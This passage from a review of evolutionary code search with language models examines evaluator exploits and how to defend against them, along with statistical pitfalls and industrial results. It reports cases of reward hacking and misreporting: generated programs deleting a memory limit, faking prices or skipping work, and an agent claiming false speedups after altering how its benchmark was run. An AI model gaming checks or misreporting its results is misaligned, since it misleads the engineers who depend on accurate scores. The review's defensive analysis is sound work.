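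| Returns a placeholder that is computed only when the evaluator compares it with the right answer | Accept only ordinary, fully computed outputs |
| Replaces the timing function | Check that the function is unchanged before and after the run |
| Calculates with less precise numbers than the task requires | Allow smaller errors in the output |

The defences can restrict legitimate programs. Parallel streams are a normal way to speed up some calculations, and forbidding them disadvantages programs that would benefit from them. *SOL-ExecBench* accepts this because the large kernels it mainly focuses on usually gain little from parallel streams.

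Its developers also ran an agent on every candidate task before release and removed those where the agent could get a high speedup by exploiting an ambiguity in the description. An engineer can test a new evaluator in a similar way by running a short search and examining the winning program before starting a long search.

### Limiting what a candidate can change

*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared edits limited to marked regions, as in AlphaEvolve, with whole-file rewrites. The study used open-source search systems on ten computer systems research problems, including PRISM and Cloudcast.

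When the model could rewrite the whole program, one PRISM program deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error and kept running without a limit. A Cloudcast program left out part of the data, which cut its apparent cost by 90%. Restricting edits to marked regions can prevent both exploits, because engineers can keep the memory limit and the code that sends the data outside those regions. Cheng and colleagues report that full rewrites made exploits more frequent and more subtle, but they give no counts.

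Restricting edits to a marked region doesn't stop exploits inside that region. In another task, the coding model had to write a program that spread the parts of a large AI model, called experts, across graphics processors so that each had a similar amount of work. The program achieved a good balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The engineer couldn't put that code off limits because the program had to assign the weights. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by requiring at least one copy of every expert. The three-transaction schedule is a similar case, because a scheduler must be able to write the schedule.

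They recommend starting with restricted edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. Before allowing full rewrites, the engineer should strip the file of any code the search doesn't need.

If the model has to edit the whole program, the evaluator can restore the important settings just before each run. Jin, Hendryx and Nath did this in *Progress over Points* (2025) for a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. A candidate program could win unfairly by training on different data, using an easier test or redefining the error measure. Their evaluator therefore supplies the data and its own error measure, whatever the candidate's code contains. It also protects the masks, which control what text the small model can see when it makes a prediction.

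This prevents candidates from improving the error measure in legitimate ways, a drawback that Jin and colleagues accept. They don't report how many exploits it stopped. It also protects only the settings that someone thought to include, and a program might change them again after it starts. The check for altered timing functions in *SOL-ExecBench* deals with such later changes.

Engineers also need to protect the correct answers. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a system for automating machine-learning work that keeps them in a private folder, separate from the data and instructions that the model can see. This prevents the model from reading the answers and writing a program that uses them, but a search can still gradually fit its programs to the answers by using thousands of scores as feedback.

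### Checking the output independently

Most of the exploits that Oved and colleagues found would have failed a simple check on the output. For the transaction task, the evaluator can count how many of the 300 transactions appear in the schedule and reject the schedule if any are missing. Oved and colleagues recommend recording a coverage figure like this for every candidate during the search, which would have made all of their reruns unnecessary.

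Rejecting incomplete candidates during the search is better than removing them afterwards, because an audit can't recover the budget already used on them. In the run with 69 copies of the exploit, much of the budget went into useless programs.

Coverage measures only whether the program handled every item. A sorting function that returns an empty list has zero coverage, but the eight-item sorter has 100% coverage because it returns every number it receives, even when most are in the wrong order. The Cloudcast plans with false prices also delivered all the data.

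To catch a false price, the evaluator has to take only the route from the candidate and calculate the score using prices from the original network. It should also independently measure any other quantity that a candidate reports about itself, such as its running time or memory use. An independent check can still repeat a mistake in the specification. If the engineer forgot that transactions must follow ordering rules, a complete schedule that breaks those rules will pass.

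### Scores that are too good to be possible

An engineer can sometimes calculate a limit that no genuine solution can exceed. Take the 26-circle problem, where the score is the sum of the radii. The circles don't overlap, so if the square's sides have length 1, their total area is at most 1:

π(r<sub>1</sub>² + r<sub>2</sub>² + … + r<sub>26</sub>²) ≤ 1

For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are the same size. The sum for 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square therefore can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. Any higher score must come from a fault in the evaluator or an exploit. The best known arrangements score about 2.636.

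*SOL-ExecBench* applies the same idea to kernels. A kernel has to do a certain number of calculations and move a certain amount of data, and the processor has a maximum speed for each. The minimum time is

T = max(calculations / calculation speed, data / memory speed)

For one of the benchmark's tasks on Nvidia's B200 processor, this limit comes to 0.06 milliseconds, so a kernel recorded at 0.01 milliseconds would need investigation. The check would probably catch the ReLU exploit too, because a real ReLU has to read every number and write a result, and the exploit does neither.

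A kernel that beats the limit is worth inspecting, but it may not be an exploit. The limit is calculated only from the size of the data, so a kernel that takes advantage of repeated values might legitimately beat it. The method also misses smaller exploits. If a genuine kernel takes ten times as long as the limit, a program that skips half the work will still be well above it.

### A second model that inspects the code

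The remaining defence is to have another model read each high-scoring program and decide whether it does the task. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a search system called Vesper, in which a separate agent reads the code of each candidate that passes the evaluator. If the agent decides that the program is an exploit, Vesper doesn't use it as a parent for new variants.

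The researchers tested Vesper on the 26-circle problem. The inspector rejected 7.8% of the candidate programs written by GPT-5.2-Codex, and 16.6% when the agents could also consult the history of the search. It rejected none written by the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. When the researchers turned inspection off, the stronger model's runs reported scores above 10 billion, while the cheaper model's highest score was a plausible 2.636. This suggests that the cheaper model wrote few or no crude exploits, rather than that the inspector missed them.

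Oved and colleagues found no exploits on the same problem in 120 runs. The results may differ because Vesper's coding agents could change any file in their working folder, including the evaluation code. In Oved and colleagues' systems, the model wrote a program and the evaluator checked its output.

The figures Ishibashi and colleagues report don't support their claim that inspection improved the stronger model's results. With inspection, the best valid scores were 2.636 and 2.631 in the two settings. Without it, the best was 2.636 in both, after they discarded every score above 3. Limiting the score worked at least as well as inspection, which used enough of the budget to reduce the number of candidates by about a quarter. The test covered only one problem, with two runs per setting, and that problem has an unusually clear limit. Inspection is likely to be more useful for problems where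 nobody can calculate such a limit.

The stronger model wrote more exploits, but in *Kevin* exploits were especially common with a small model. The two results may have different causes. A small model that can't write a correct kernel gets rewards only for exploits, so training reinforces them. A stronger model can solve the task but can also find faults in the evaluator that a weaker one would miss. Moving to a stronger model may therefore remove one kind of exploit and introduce another.

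Zhang and colleagues used two models to inspect the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch under their stricter rules. Both models flagged the same six. The researchers read these and found four exploits and two legitimate kernels tuned for a particular size. Four in 453 is under 1%, so the new tests seem to have removed most exploits of this kind, though the count leaves out any that only one model flagged or that both missed. The researchers then generated new kernels without showing the model the test inputs or their sizes, and the four exploits no longer worked.

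Models are less reliable at judging whether a kernel is correct. Lange and colleagues built three model-based checkers and tuned each on 30 kernels. The checkers were right 82% of the time for compilation, 80% for memory use and 73% for numerical accuracy. With so few kernels, the true accuracy of the numerical checker could be anywhere from about 56% to 86%. The researchers used the checkers to choose which four of every eight kernels to test on a real processor. A checker's mistake wastes a test or loses a good candidate, but it doesn't put an incorrect kernel into service.

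A model that reads source code can also miss behavior that isn't visible in the source. Some submissions to *SOL-ExecBench* contained machine code disguised as ordinary text and loaded it when they ran. The benchmark combines a judge model with the automatic checks in the table above, and people review every solution before it becomes a new baseline.

Reviewing every candidate by hand would take far too long, but an engineer can review them from the highest score down and stop at the first one that passes. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used this order, with automated reviewers, on Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the researchers started with the fastest kernel listed as correct and moved to the next fastest if the review found that it was an exploit or only called PyTorch. In a run like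 the worst one in the transaction audit, an engineer would reject 69 programs before reaching one that might be genuine.

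## Whether the measured gains hold up

Even a correct program that doesn't exploit the evaluator may score well because of a lucky timing measurement. If the evaluator times 1,000 equally fast programs once each, and the measurements have a standard deviation of 1%, the top-scoring one will look about 3.2% faster than it is.

### Selection from noisy scores

Real candidates do differ, so a winner is usually partly good and partly lucky. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the lucky part. Leaving aside errors that affect every candidate equally, the top score is too high by an average of

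(1 − h²) σ κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and κ is how many standard deviations the best candidate is expected to lie above the mean (3.2 for 1,000 candidates). h² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. The table applies the formula to 1,000 programs with a timing error of 1%.

| Real spread in speed (standard deviation) | Winner's apparent lead over the average | Winner's real lead |
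|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| 3% | 10.2% | 9.2% |

Measurement noise does little harm early in a search, when some candidates are much better than others. It matters more towards the end, when the system is choosing among near-copies of a good program.

Evolutionary search can also accept changes that make a program worse. Suppose an edit slows a program by 1% and the timing error is also 1%. The edited program will look faster about 16% of the time. In those cases, the error favours it by 1.53% on average, so the system records a gain of about 0.5% and builds on a slower program. If the system never times that program again, later candidates also have to beat the inflated score.

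Timing the winner again corrects for this bias, because the luck that got it selected doesn't carry over to new runs. Timing all 1,000 programs 100 times each would take 100,000 runs. Timing each program once and then the best 20 another 100 times takes 3,000 runs and cuts the error for those 20 to 0.1%. Picking the fastest of the 20 from the new timings reintroduces some bias, but less than 0.2%. Repetition only averages out errors that vary from run to run. If the processor was cooler when the new program ran, every timing will make that program look faster, so it's better to alternate the old and new programs in one session.

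In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested how well agent scaffolds found by search perform on new questions. These scaffolds are programs that combine several model calls to answer a question. The searches chose scaffolds by their accuracy on a 2024 mathematics contest, running each question three times. The researchers then tested the winners on the 2025 contest. Accuracy fell by more than 10% for every search method, but by only about 5% for a hand-written scaffold that takes a majority vote.

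When the researchers ran the chosen scaffolds ten times on the 2024 questions, the scores were also lower than the search had reported. The 2025 questions may have been harder, but that can't explain the lower scores on the 2024 questions. The researchers estimate that reducing the standard deviation to half a percentage point would take about 60 runs per question. With three runs it would be about 2.2 points, enough to make the best of 50 equally good scaffolds look 5 points better than it is.

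Giving extra runs to only the top 20% of scaffolds costs about half as much as giving them to all. With this method and a more robust way of comparing results, plain random sampling found a scaffold that beat every scaffold from the noisier searches and roughly matched a majority vote of ten.

Detecting overfitting requires a test on held-out data, because measuring again on the same inputs can't reveal it. A search can also use held-out data to choose its final program. *Improving VLMs on Scientific Chart Analysis via Autonomous Evolution* (2026) describes a search that ranks its population by accuracy on training data but returns the program with the best accuracy on held-out data. That program's held-out score is slightly too high because it was selected as the best of several. An unbiased score requires a third set of data that wasn't used to choose the program.

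### What 121 recorded searches changed

Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs that allow a closer look at where gains come from. The runs cover six mathematical problems in Python and ten C++ problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. Five language models wrote the programs. The four systems were OpenEvolve, EvoX, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA, which turns the results of earlier attempts into written lessons for the model.

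AtCoder's problems have no known perfect answer, so contestants compete for the highest score. The searches used public test cases, and AtCoder keeps private ones for the final ranking. For each of 30 system-problem pairs, Pelleriti and colleagues compared the best program with the seed on the private tests.

| System | Pairings | Better than the seed | No change | Worse than the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
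| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

In nine cases the public score rose while the private score fell. The researchers conclude that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. By the counts in the table, ShinkaEvolve would also meet that threshold, with two problems out of six, but so few problems are weak evidence either way.

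Six of the nine losses were under 70 points on AtCoder's rating scale, where each rank spans 400 points. The other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. Some gains were just as large. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 points on the private tests and ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610, although both had improved on the public tests. An engineer with only the public scores could not have told which program to keep.

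Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether a breakthrough would happen again. For 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score, they gave a model the same prompt ten times. The new programs nearly always ran, and almost none was identical to the original. Their median score was 0.76 times the original score.

That figure is not 76% of the improvement. The prompt already contained a good program, and a model that returned it unchanged would often score nearly as high as the breakthrough. In one example, the repeats mostly returned to the parent program and still reached 0.96. In another, on circle packing, they matched the breakthrough almost exactly. Engineers should save every program that matters, because rerunning the same prompt and settings won't reliably reproduce it.

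In the median run, about 30% of the lines added to a program restored lines that an earlier edit had deleted from one of its ancestors, typically five rounds before. This share rose during the run in 118 of 121 cases. One search changed a setting from 0.99992 to 0.99988, changed it back a few rounds later, then deleted and restored it again.

Some of this repetition may be sensible, since a value that failed in one version of a program can work in another. The 30% may also include more than exact repeats. The main text describes a count of identical lines only, but according to an appendix, the figure includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as comments and spacing.

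Changing numbers was the most common kind of edit. Edits that replaced part of the algorithm, or made the same calculation more efficient, were rarer and more likely to raise the score. Adding or removing an outside software library appeared to help most, with 3.6 times the odds of an improvement. But a language model labelled the edits, and outside libraries were the one category where its labels didn't agree well with a person's.

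If so much of a search goes into adjusting numbers, an ordinary tuning program might do that part more efficiently. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and asked a model to pick the constants worth tuning, usually about six. They then tuned those constants with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that chooses each new setting based on the results so far. They allowed 24 evaluations per program and left the rest of the code unchanged.

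Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. For 15 of them, all on mathematical tasks, the researchers compared the tuned program with the best program from the whole run, and the tuned program matched or beat it 13 times. The largest difference came on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. A full run of 100 rounds scored 0.521, while tuning a program from the middle of that run brought the score to 0.886.

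The search still had to find the algorithm that the tuner improved. But on these tasks, 24 evaluations and a single call to a language model could have replaced much of the later searching. The effect of tuning also complicates comparisons between systems, since one may score higher only because its program happened to expose more useful constants.

### Two searches followed onto new data

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to flag harmful requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a search over about 2,500 designs for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The search started from a known design, the attention probe, and minimised a weighted error on validation data.

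The validation error dropped sharply early in the run. Kramár and colleagues attribute much of this drop to "climbing randomness". A probe's accuracy depends on its random starting values, and the search was partly selecting lucky ones. They responded by having the evaluator train each design several times. They also recommend starting with a small search, checking it on measures it isn't optimising, and fixing the evaluator before running a larger one.

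Some of the gain held up in the final comparison, which used new training data and a different weighting of errors. The test error fell from 3.53% for the attention probe to 2.53% for AlphaEvolve's last design, a smaller improvement than the researchers had expected from the progress of the search. A probe they designed themselves reached 2.64%, and the difference from AlphaEvolve's result was well within the noise.

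The overall error also doesn't show that AlphaEvolve's design was better than the attention probe at catching some attacks and worse at catching others. On very long prompts, it missed 5% of attacks, while the probe missed 88%. On attacks disguised with known jailbreaks (wordings that get past a model's safeguards), it missed 11.3%, compared with 2.4% for the probe and 42% for a design from earlier in the search. The score used in the search included long prompts but not jailbreaks.

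The software engineer Dan Luu describes a looser experiment of his own in *The benchmarkpocalypse*. He had a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol spend a month, with almost no supervision, improving an engine for regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. The agent's target was rebar, a broad public benchmark, and it had instructions not to overfit. At the end it reported that the engine was 1.4 times as fast as the one commonly used with the Rust programming language.

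Luu then tried the engine on a second set of benchmarks, from the search tool ripgrep. It was 10 times slower than Rust's engine, not counting cases that took too long to finish. Luu told the agent that its work would be judged on a held-out benchmark. After the agent did more work, the engine was 2.4 times slower than Rust's on the held-out set, and about 4 times slower on the cases that seemed to matter most.

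The original claim of 1.4 times faster was wrong as well. The agent had changed how the benchmark called the engine, and once that was corrected, the engine was 1.5 times slower than Rust's on rebar too. A few more hours of work produced a new claim of 1.28 times faster, which was also wrong because, for one pattern, the engine was returning the number of matches without reading the text.

Luu wrote this up quickly and warns that other figures may be wrong. It is also a single case, and the agent kept working after it was told about the held-out test, so some of the improvement might have come anyway. Still, instructing the agent not to overfit achieved little, and it improved a lot after learning of the test. Telling the agent that a held-out test exists has no downside, provided it can't access the test.

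In a later experiment that Luu describes in *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, an agent built the engine's slower-starting, faster-running mode into ripgrep. A few very simple searches ran 2 to 4 times as fast, but the gain was about 7% on held-out searches typical of Luu's own work.

Access to an evaluator's source code can also encourage overfitting, because the code may contain the fixed test cases. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) compared searches with and without this access on a signal-processing task, using three systems and three runs of each setting. Access raised the average score by 0.093 on the original cases, but by only 0.009 on cases with new kinds of signal and noise. On the new cases, one system still gained 0.066, while the other two did slightly worse than without access. On circle packing, which has no new cases to generalise to, access changed the score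 by less than 1%.

### What the search adds to repeated sampling

A gain can pass all these checks and still have little to do with the evolutionary search. If the model can write an equally good program given enough independent attempts, the islands, archives and parent-selection rules were unnecessary.

Gideoni and colleagues compared evolutionary systems with two much simpler methods. The first is independent sampling. In the second, the model generates a batch of programs, is shown a random selection of those that ran without errors, regardless of score, and then generates another batch.

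One comparison tested ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and a batch method on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the batch method matched or beat it on six. Both took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten hours for ShinkaEvolve, because they are easier to run in parallel. The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so a few of these results might change if the runs were repeated.

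Results were similar on other tasks. In ten machine-learning competitions, the batch method beat AIDE, a system built for such contests, six times, while independent sampling beat it only twice. On ten AtCoder problems, with 50 programs per method, both the batch method and independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. However, 50 programs is a short run for an evolutionary system, and the scores came from public tests, which Pelleriti and colleagues found did not reliably predict private test scores.

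The problem's setup mattered more than the choice of method. AlphaEvolve had improved one bound, where lower is better, from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all the methods in the comparison reached the same value. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, a gain about 20 times as large. Expert advice in the prompt also had a big effect. ShinkaEvolve found the best circle packing in all three runs with its usual advice, and in one of three without it.

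The simple methods' success at $20 didn't extend to one of the nine problems, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, and none of the $20 searches got past 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so the result can't show how much its search method contributed.

Oved and colleagues compared evolution with independent sampling at equal numbers of tokens, using the 600 searches they had audited for exploits. Studies usually give the two methods equal numbers of candidates. Each evolutionary candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because the prompt contains the program to be edited and several earlier ones, while each independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. For the same number of tokens, sampling gets nearly six times as many attempts.

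On that basis, and without exploits such as the three-transaction schedule, evolution led by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 combinations of task and system and trailed on one by about 1%, which is within the margin of error. On the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it led by 23% to 28%. The researchers think that a long series of small improvements helps on this problem, while on the others a fresh attempt is nearly as good as an edit.

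Those figures are for GPT-5 mini. The researchers repeated parts of the comparison with two other models, and the table gives the range of evolution's lead across all three models.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 23% to 28% | 17% to 26% | Not tested |
| Circle packing | 1% to 4% | 1% to 7% | Not tested |
| Cloudcast | −1% to 5% | Not tested | 53% to 59% |
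| Transaction scheduling | 2% to 4% | Not tested | 15% to 25% |
| PRISM | Under 1% | Not tested | 6% to 15% |

Evolution was clearly ahead with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same three engineering tasks where it had barely helped GPT-5 mini. So its small leads with GPT-5 mini don't show that evolution can't help on those tasks.

The comparison also ended at a point that favoured sampling. The researchers had 8,000 independent samples per task, which limited the comparison to about a fifth of the evolutionary runs' full budget. Sampling had nearly levelled off by then. The final doubling of the sample count added nothing on circle packing, less than 0.5% on PRISM and transaction scheduling, 1.4% on the Heilbronn problem and 3.6% on Cloudcast. Evolution was still improving, so a longer comparison would probably have widened its lead.

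Comparing the methods by token count may be unfair to evolution. Most of its extra tokens are in the prompt, and providers usually charge less for reading text than for writing it. Token counts also leave out evaluator runs, and sampling needs nearly six times as many of these as evolution. The difference hardly matters when each test takes a second, but it does when each takes hours.

A small percentage gain can matter a great deal. In circle packing, a 4% lead separates the best known result, 2.636, from about 2.53, which would be too weak to publish. In a data centre, 4% more throughput could pay for the search many times over.

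How many times each system runs also affects which one looks best. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three systems 40 times on each task. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve had the best average result from a single run, but EvoX was ahead when comparing each system's best of 40 runs. EvoX went from last to first on Cloudcast. The later audit found that EvoX's top result there was a plan with a false price, so an exploit may explain part of that change. Longer runs didn't always help. AdaEvolve did best on transaction scheduling with about 40 rounds per run instead of 200, although that task's scores also included exploits.

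*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tested a simpler method that still uses feedback but stores only the best program so far, with no archive and nothing to encourage variety. Each round, the model writes up to 512 separate edits of that program, and the best edit replaces it if it scores at least as well.

On circle packing, this approach reached 2.63598 in under five hours with a small open model, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. It also beat repeated sampling, in which the model always edited the original program. On a second problem, it had the best single result, again slightly better than AlphaEvolve's. On a third, all the methods did about equally well and fell short of AlphaEvolve. These results suggest that evolution's advantage comes more from building on a good program than from the rules for keeping variety. But each result comes from three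 runs on one mathematical problem, with a different model for each problem, so it's too early to say that archives are useless.

The method never scores its best program a second time. This is harmless in circle packing, because a valid arrangement found by luck is still valid. In a search for faster code, a program with one lucky timing could stay at the top and keep out programs that are actually faster. An engineer who uses the method for this should time the current best program again in every round.

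## What has been reported from real deployments

When a company runs a search on its own software, it usually publishes only a percentage and a few sentences, so outsiders can't rerun the winning programs under stricter rules as researchers can with a benchmark. The percentage means little unless the company also identifies the baseline (the program that was replaced) and explains how it checked that the new program works.

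### Google's scheduling rule

Google's cluster manager, Borg, decides which machine in a data centre runs each job. If a machine runs out of memory while much of its processor is still free, no further job can use that processor capacity. Engineers call this unused capacity stranded resources, according to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*. AlphaEvolve found a short rule for scoring the machines that could take a job. Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources and had been in production for over a year by May 2025.

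The baseline was the scheduling rule Borg already used. During the search, a simulator replayed past workloads to score each candidate. Novikov and colleagues then tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. After Google released the rule across its data centres, new measurements matched the simulator's. These measurements are all Google's own, but few other industrial reports include both a held-out test and a measurement after release. A poor scheduling rule is also less dangerous than a wrong sorting function, because it wastes capacity but each job still runs correctly as long as other code keeps jobs off machines without enough room.

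Novikov and colleagues preferred the evolved rule to a neural network trained by trial and error because the rule performed better and because engineers can read it, debug it and predict what it will do. If Borg starts putting jobs on unexpected machines, an engineer can enter one machine's free memory and processor capacity into the rule, which is only a few lines long, and see how it produced the score. A neural network computes its score from many learned weights, and correcting it usually means retraining it.

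### Google's chips, kernels and database

AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a heavily optimised matrix multiplication circuit for Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). The chip's designers confirmed that the new circuit was correct, and Google added it to a forthcoming TPU. However, Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that software used later in the design process independently found the same saving. The finished chip would therefore probably have been no worse without AlphaEvolve.

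In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues announced that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for TPU design. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, called one of its circuits "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the next generation of chips. A faulty circuit is very expensive to replace, so Google presumably verified this one thoroughly. But the announcement gives no details of the checks, the baseline or the size of the saving.

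AlphaEvolve changed how a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models divides a large matrix multiplication into smaller blocks. The kernel became 23% faster than with the rule that Google's experts had written, and Novikov and colleagues report that Gemini's training time fell by 1%. These figures are consistent if the kernel previously took about 5% of the training time. Different block sizes give the same result apart from rounding, so there is a limit to how much can go wrong.

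AlphaEvolve also made FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, up to 32.5% faster. To do this, it edited low-level code that engineers normally leave to a compiler, which raised the risk of subtle errors. Candidates had to match the original's output on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. Google describes this result as a source of future savings and doesn't say that the code is in use.

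Spanner, one of Google's main databases, stores new data in sorted files and later merges them. This merging, called compaction, makes Spanner write the same data to disk several times. The amount of data written to disk divided by the amount in the original request is called write amplification. AlphaEvolve's new compaction rules reduced it by 20%, so a database that used to write 10 bytes for each byte received would now write 8.

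One way to get this saving is to merge files less often, but that usually leaves more files to search when someone reads the data. The announcement doesn't identify which workloads the 20% covers. It also gives no figures for reading speed or disk space, so it is unclear whether the change made either worse.

### Compiler rules

The May 2026 announcement also credits AlphaEvolve with helping cut the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%. This figure probably comes from Magellan, a Google project that evolves the decision rules inside compilers. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to judge the figure.

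One of these rules decides when to inline a function, or replace a call to it with a copy of its code. Copying tends to make a program bigger, but if the function has only one caller, the compiler can then delete the original. Magellan's rule takes advantage of this. The search started from a rule that never inlined anything. After a day and a half, its best rule made an internal search application 5.23% smaller than LLVM's standard rule did.

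The evolved rule reduced the size of more than ten production programs by an average of 8.79%. Google already had a neural network for this decision, which achieved a reduction of 8.52%, so programs built with the evolved rule are only about 0.3% smaller than those built with the network. The network was two years old, and a newly trained one might have done better.

The stronger argument for the evolved rule is that it is easier to maintain. It has 143 lines of ordinary C++, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's standard rule, and engineers can add the evolved rule to the compiler without building in a neural network. Chen, Novikov and colleagues caution that a rule covering as much as LLVM's might not be as short. The evolved rule also kept working as the search application changed, with reductions between 5.75% and 5.95% on four monthly versions.

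A bad inlining rule can't make a compiled program wrong, because existing LLVM code checks that each inlining is legal before consulting the rule. The search can still waste a lot of effort on invalid rules. When the model wrote complete rules, including the numbers, more than 65% were invalid. This fell to 13% when a separate tuning program chose the numbers.

Making programs faster proved much harder than making them smaller. In a talk on Magellan, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2025) presented a rule with which their test program, the compiler clang, ran 0.2% slower than with LLVM's standard rule. In the later paper, a search with Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped improving at 2.4% slower than the standard rule, and one with Gemini 3 Pro ran for about a week without beating it. The researchers then gave Gemini 3 Pro the earlier search's best rule as a starting point, and the resulting rule beat the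 standard one by 0.61%.

The 0.61% may be partly luck, because it is the best of many noisy measurements. Chen, Novikov and colleagues tested the size rule on later versions and other programs, but they report the speed rule's result only on clang. They call the size rule ready for production but give no results from production use.

### Encryption on Google's chips

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* reports a search for faster programs that calculate on data without decrypting it. The baselines were hand-optimised programs from two specialist libraries. Within 24 hours on 100 TPUs, the search made one basic operation 2.5 times as fast (4 milliseconds instead of 10). Two operations in another encryption scheme became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast.

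For the operation with the largest gain, the evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate, decrypted the output and compared it with the expected answer. It also rejected changes to the encryption settings that would weaken security below the usual standard. An early version didn't test every value in a lookup table with three binary inputs, which has only eight combinations, and the researchers had to extend it to guard against exploits.

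The most valuable edit deleted a conversion to 8-bit integers. The numbers lie between 0 and 255, and the format already in use can represent all of them exactly. The deletion is safe only while the numbers stay in that range, so anyone who later changes how the library prepares its data needs to know about this limit.

Some attempts failed. Speeding up polynomial multiplication alone did not make the complete operation faster, and the search succeeded only after the researchers scored the whole calculation. They have a programmer review the winning code before merging it, because they consider automatic equivalence checking for such programs an unsolved problem. The three main edits are in a public code repository, so outside engineers can inspect and time them.

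### Meta's kernels

Meta's KernelEvolve searches for kernels for ad-ranking models. It supports Nvidia and AMD processors as well as Meta's own MTIA chips. Meta's engineering post *KernelEvolve* (2026) reports that one advertising model handled over 60% more requests on Nvidia processors than a baseline that already used PyTorch's compiler and the chipmaker's optimised libraries. It also reports that an advertising model's training throughput rose by more than 25% on MTIA chips.

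These figures cover whole models, which makes them more informative than speedups of single kernels. In a paper with the same title, Liao, Qin and colleagues (2025) report that individual kernels ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as their PyTorch baselines. If a kernel takes 2% of a model's running time, even a 17-fold speedup cuts the total by less than 2%. The 17-fold result was on an MTIA chip, where the PyTorch baseline may have been slow because few people have written fast code for Meta's in-house hardware.

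Meta's two accounts describe the correctness check differently. According to the engineering post, a kernel's output must match the reference program's output bit for bit. Liao, Qin and colleagues describe a comparison that allows small differences, depending on the precision of the numbers. Their version is more plausible, since fast kernels often add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. But a tolerance can also let through a slightly wrong kernel.

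The file generated for each candidate contains the kernel, the reference program and the code that creates test inputs. If the language model can change all three, a wrong kernel could pass because the model also changed the reference or the inputs.

Liao, Qin and colleagues tested KernelEvolve on 160 standard operations across three kinds of chip, and its kernels were correct for all 480 combinations. KernelEvolve also produced correct kernels for all 250 KernelBench tasks, and Meta reports that every one was faster than PyTorch. The speed claim needs some caution because Zhang and colleagues found that KernelBench has a weak baseline and narrow test inputs.

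### Seven functions at Salesforce

Salesforce has a search system called CodeEvolve, unrelated to the open-source one of the same name. In *CodeEvolve*, Borra, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it on seven Java functions from the company's main production codebase. They chose the functions by measuring where the software spent its time. The table shows how many times faster each function became with a single language model call and with the full search.

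| Function's task | Main change | One call | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter a collection | Use a hash set instead of scanning a list | 42.31 | 90.34 |
| Generate variants of an identifier | Remove a loop that matched text patterns | 1.58 | 8.44 |
| Compute a hash for a domain name | Use a simpler calculation | 1.32 | 2.06 |
| Create a name object | Cut the text at one point instead of splitting it | 0.85 | 1.85 |
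| Compare two names | Stop early if both are the same object | 1.16 | 1.39 |
| Compute a hash for a field | Avoid creating a temporary array | 1.38 | 1.27 |
| Write out a record | Replace plain text instead of a pattern | 1.26 | 1.21 |

The search's average speedup was 15.22 times, but the median was 1.85. Without the first function, the average falls to 2.7.

The first function used to scan a whole list for every item it checked. With 1,000 items on each side, that can take a million comparisons. The new version uses a hash set, which finds an item in roughly one step, so it needs about 2,000 steps. The speedup depends on the size of the collections and would be small for short ones. Many programmers would recognise this fault once they had located it by measurement.

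The comparison with a single call is also uneven, because the single calls used Claude 4 Sonnet while the search results are averages over four other models. Some of the difference may come from the models.

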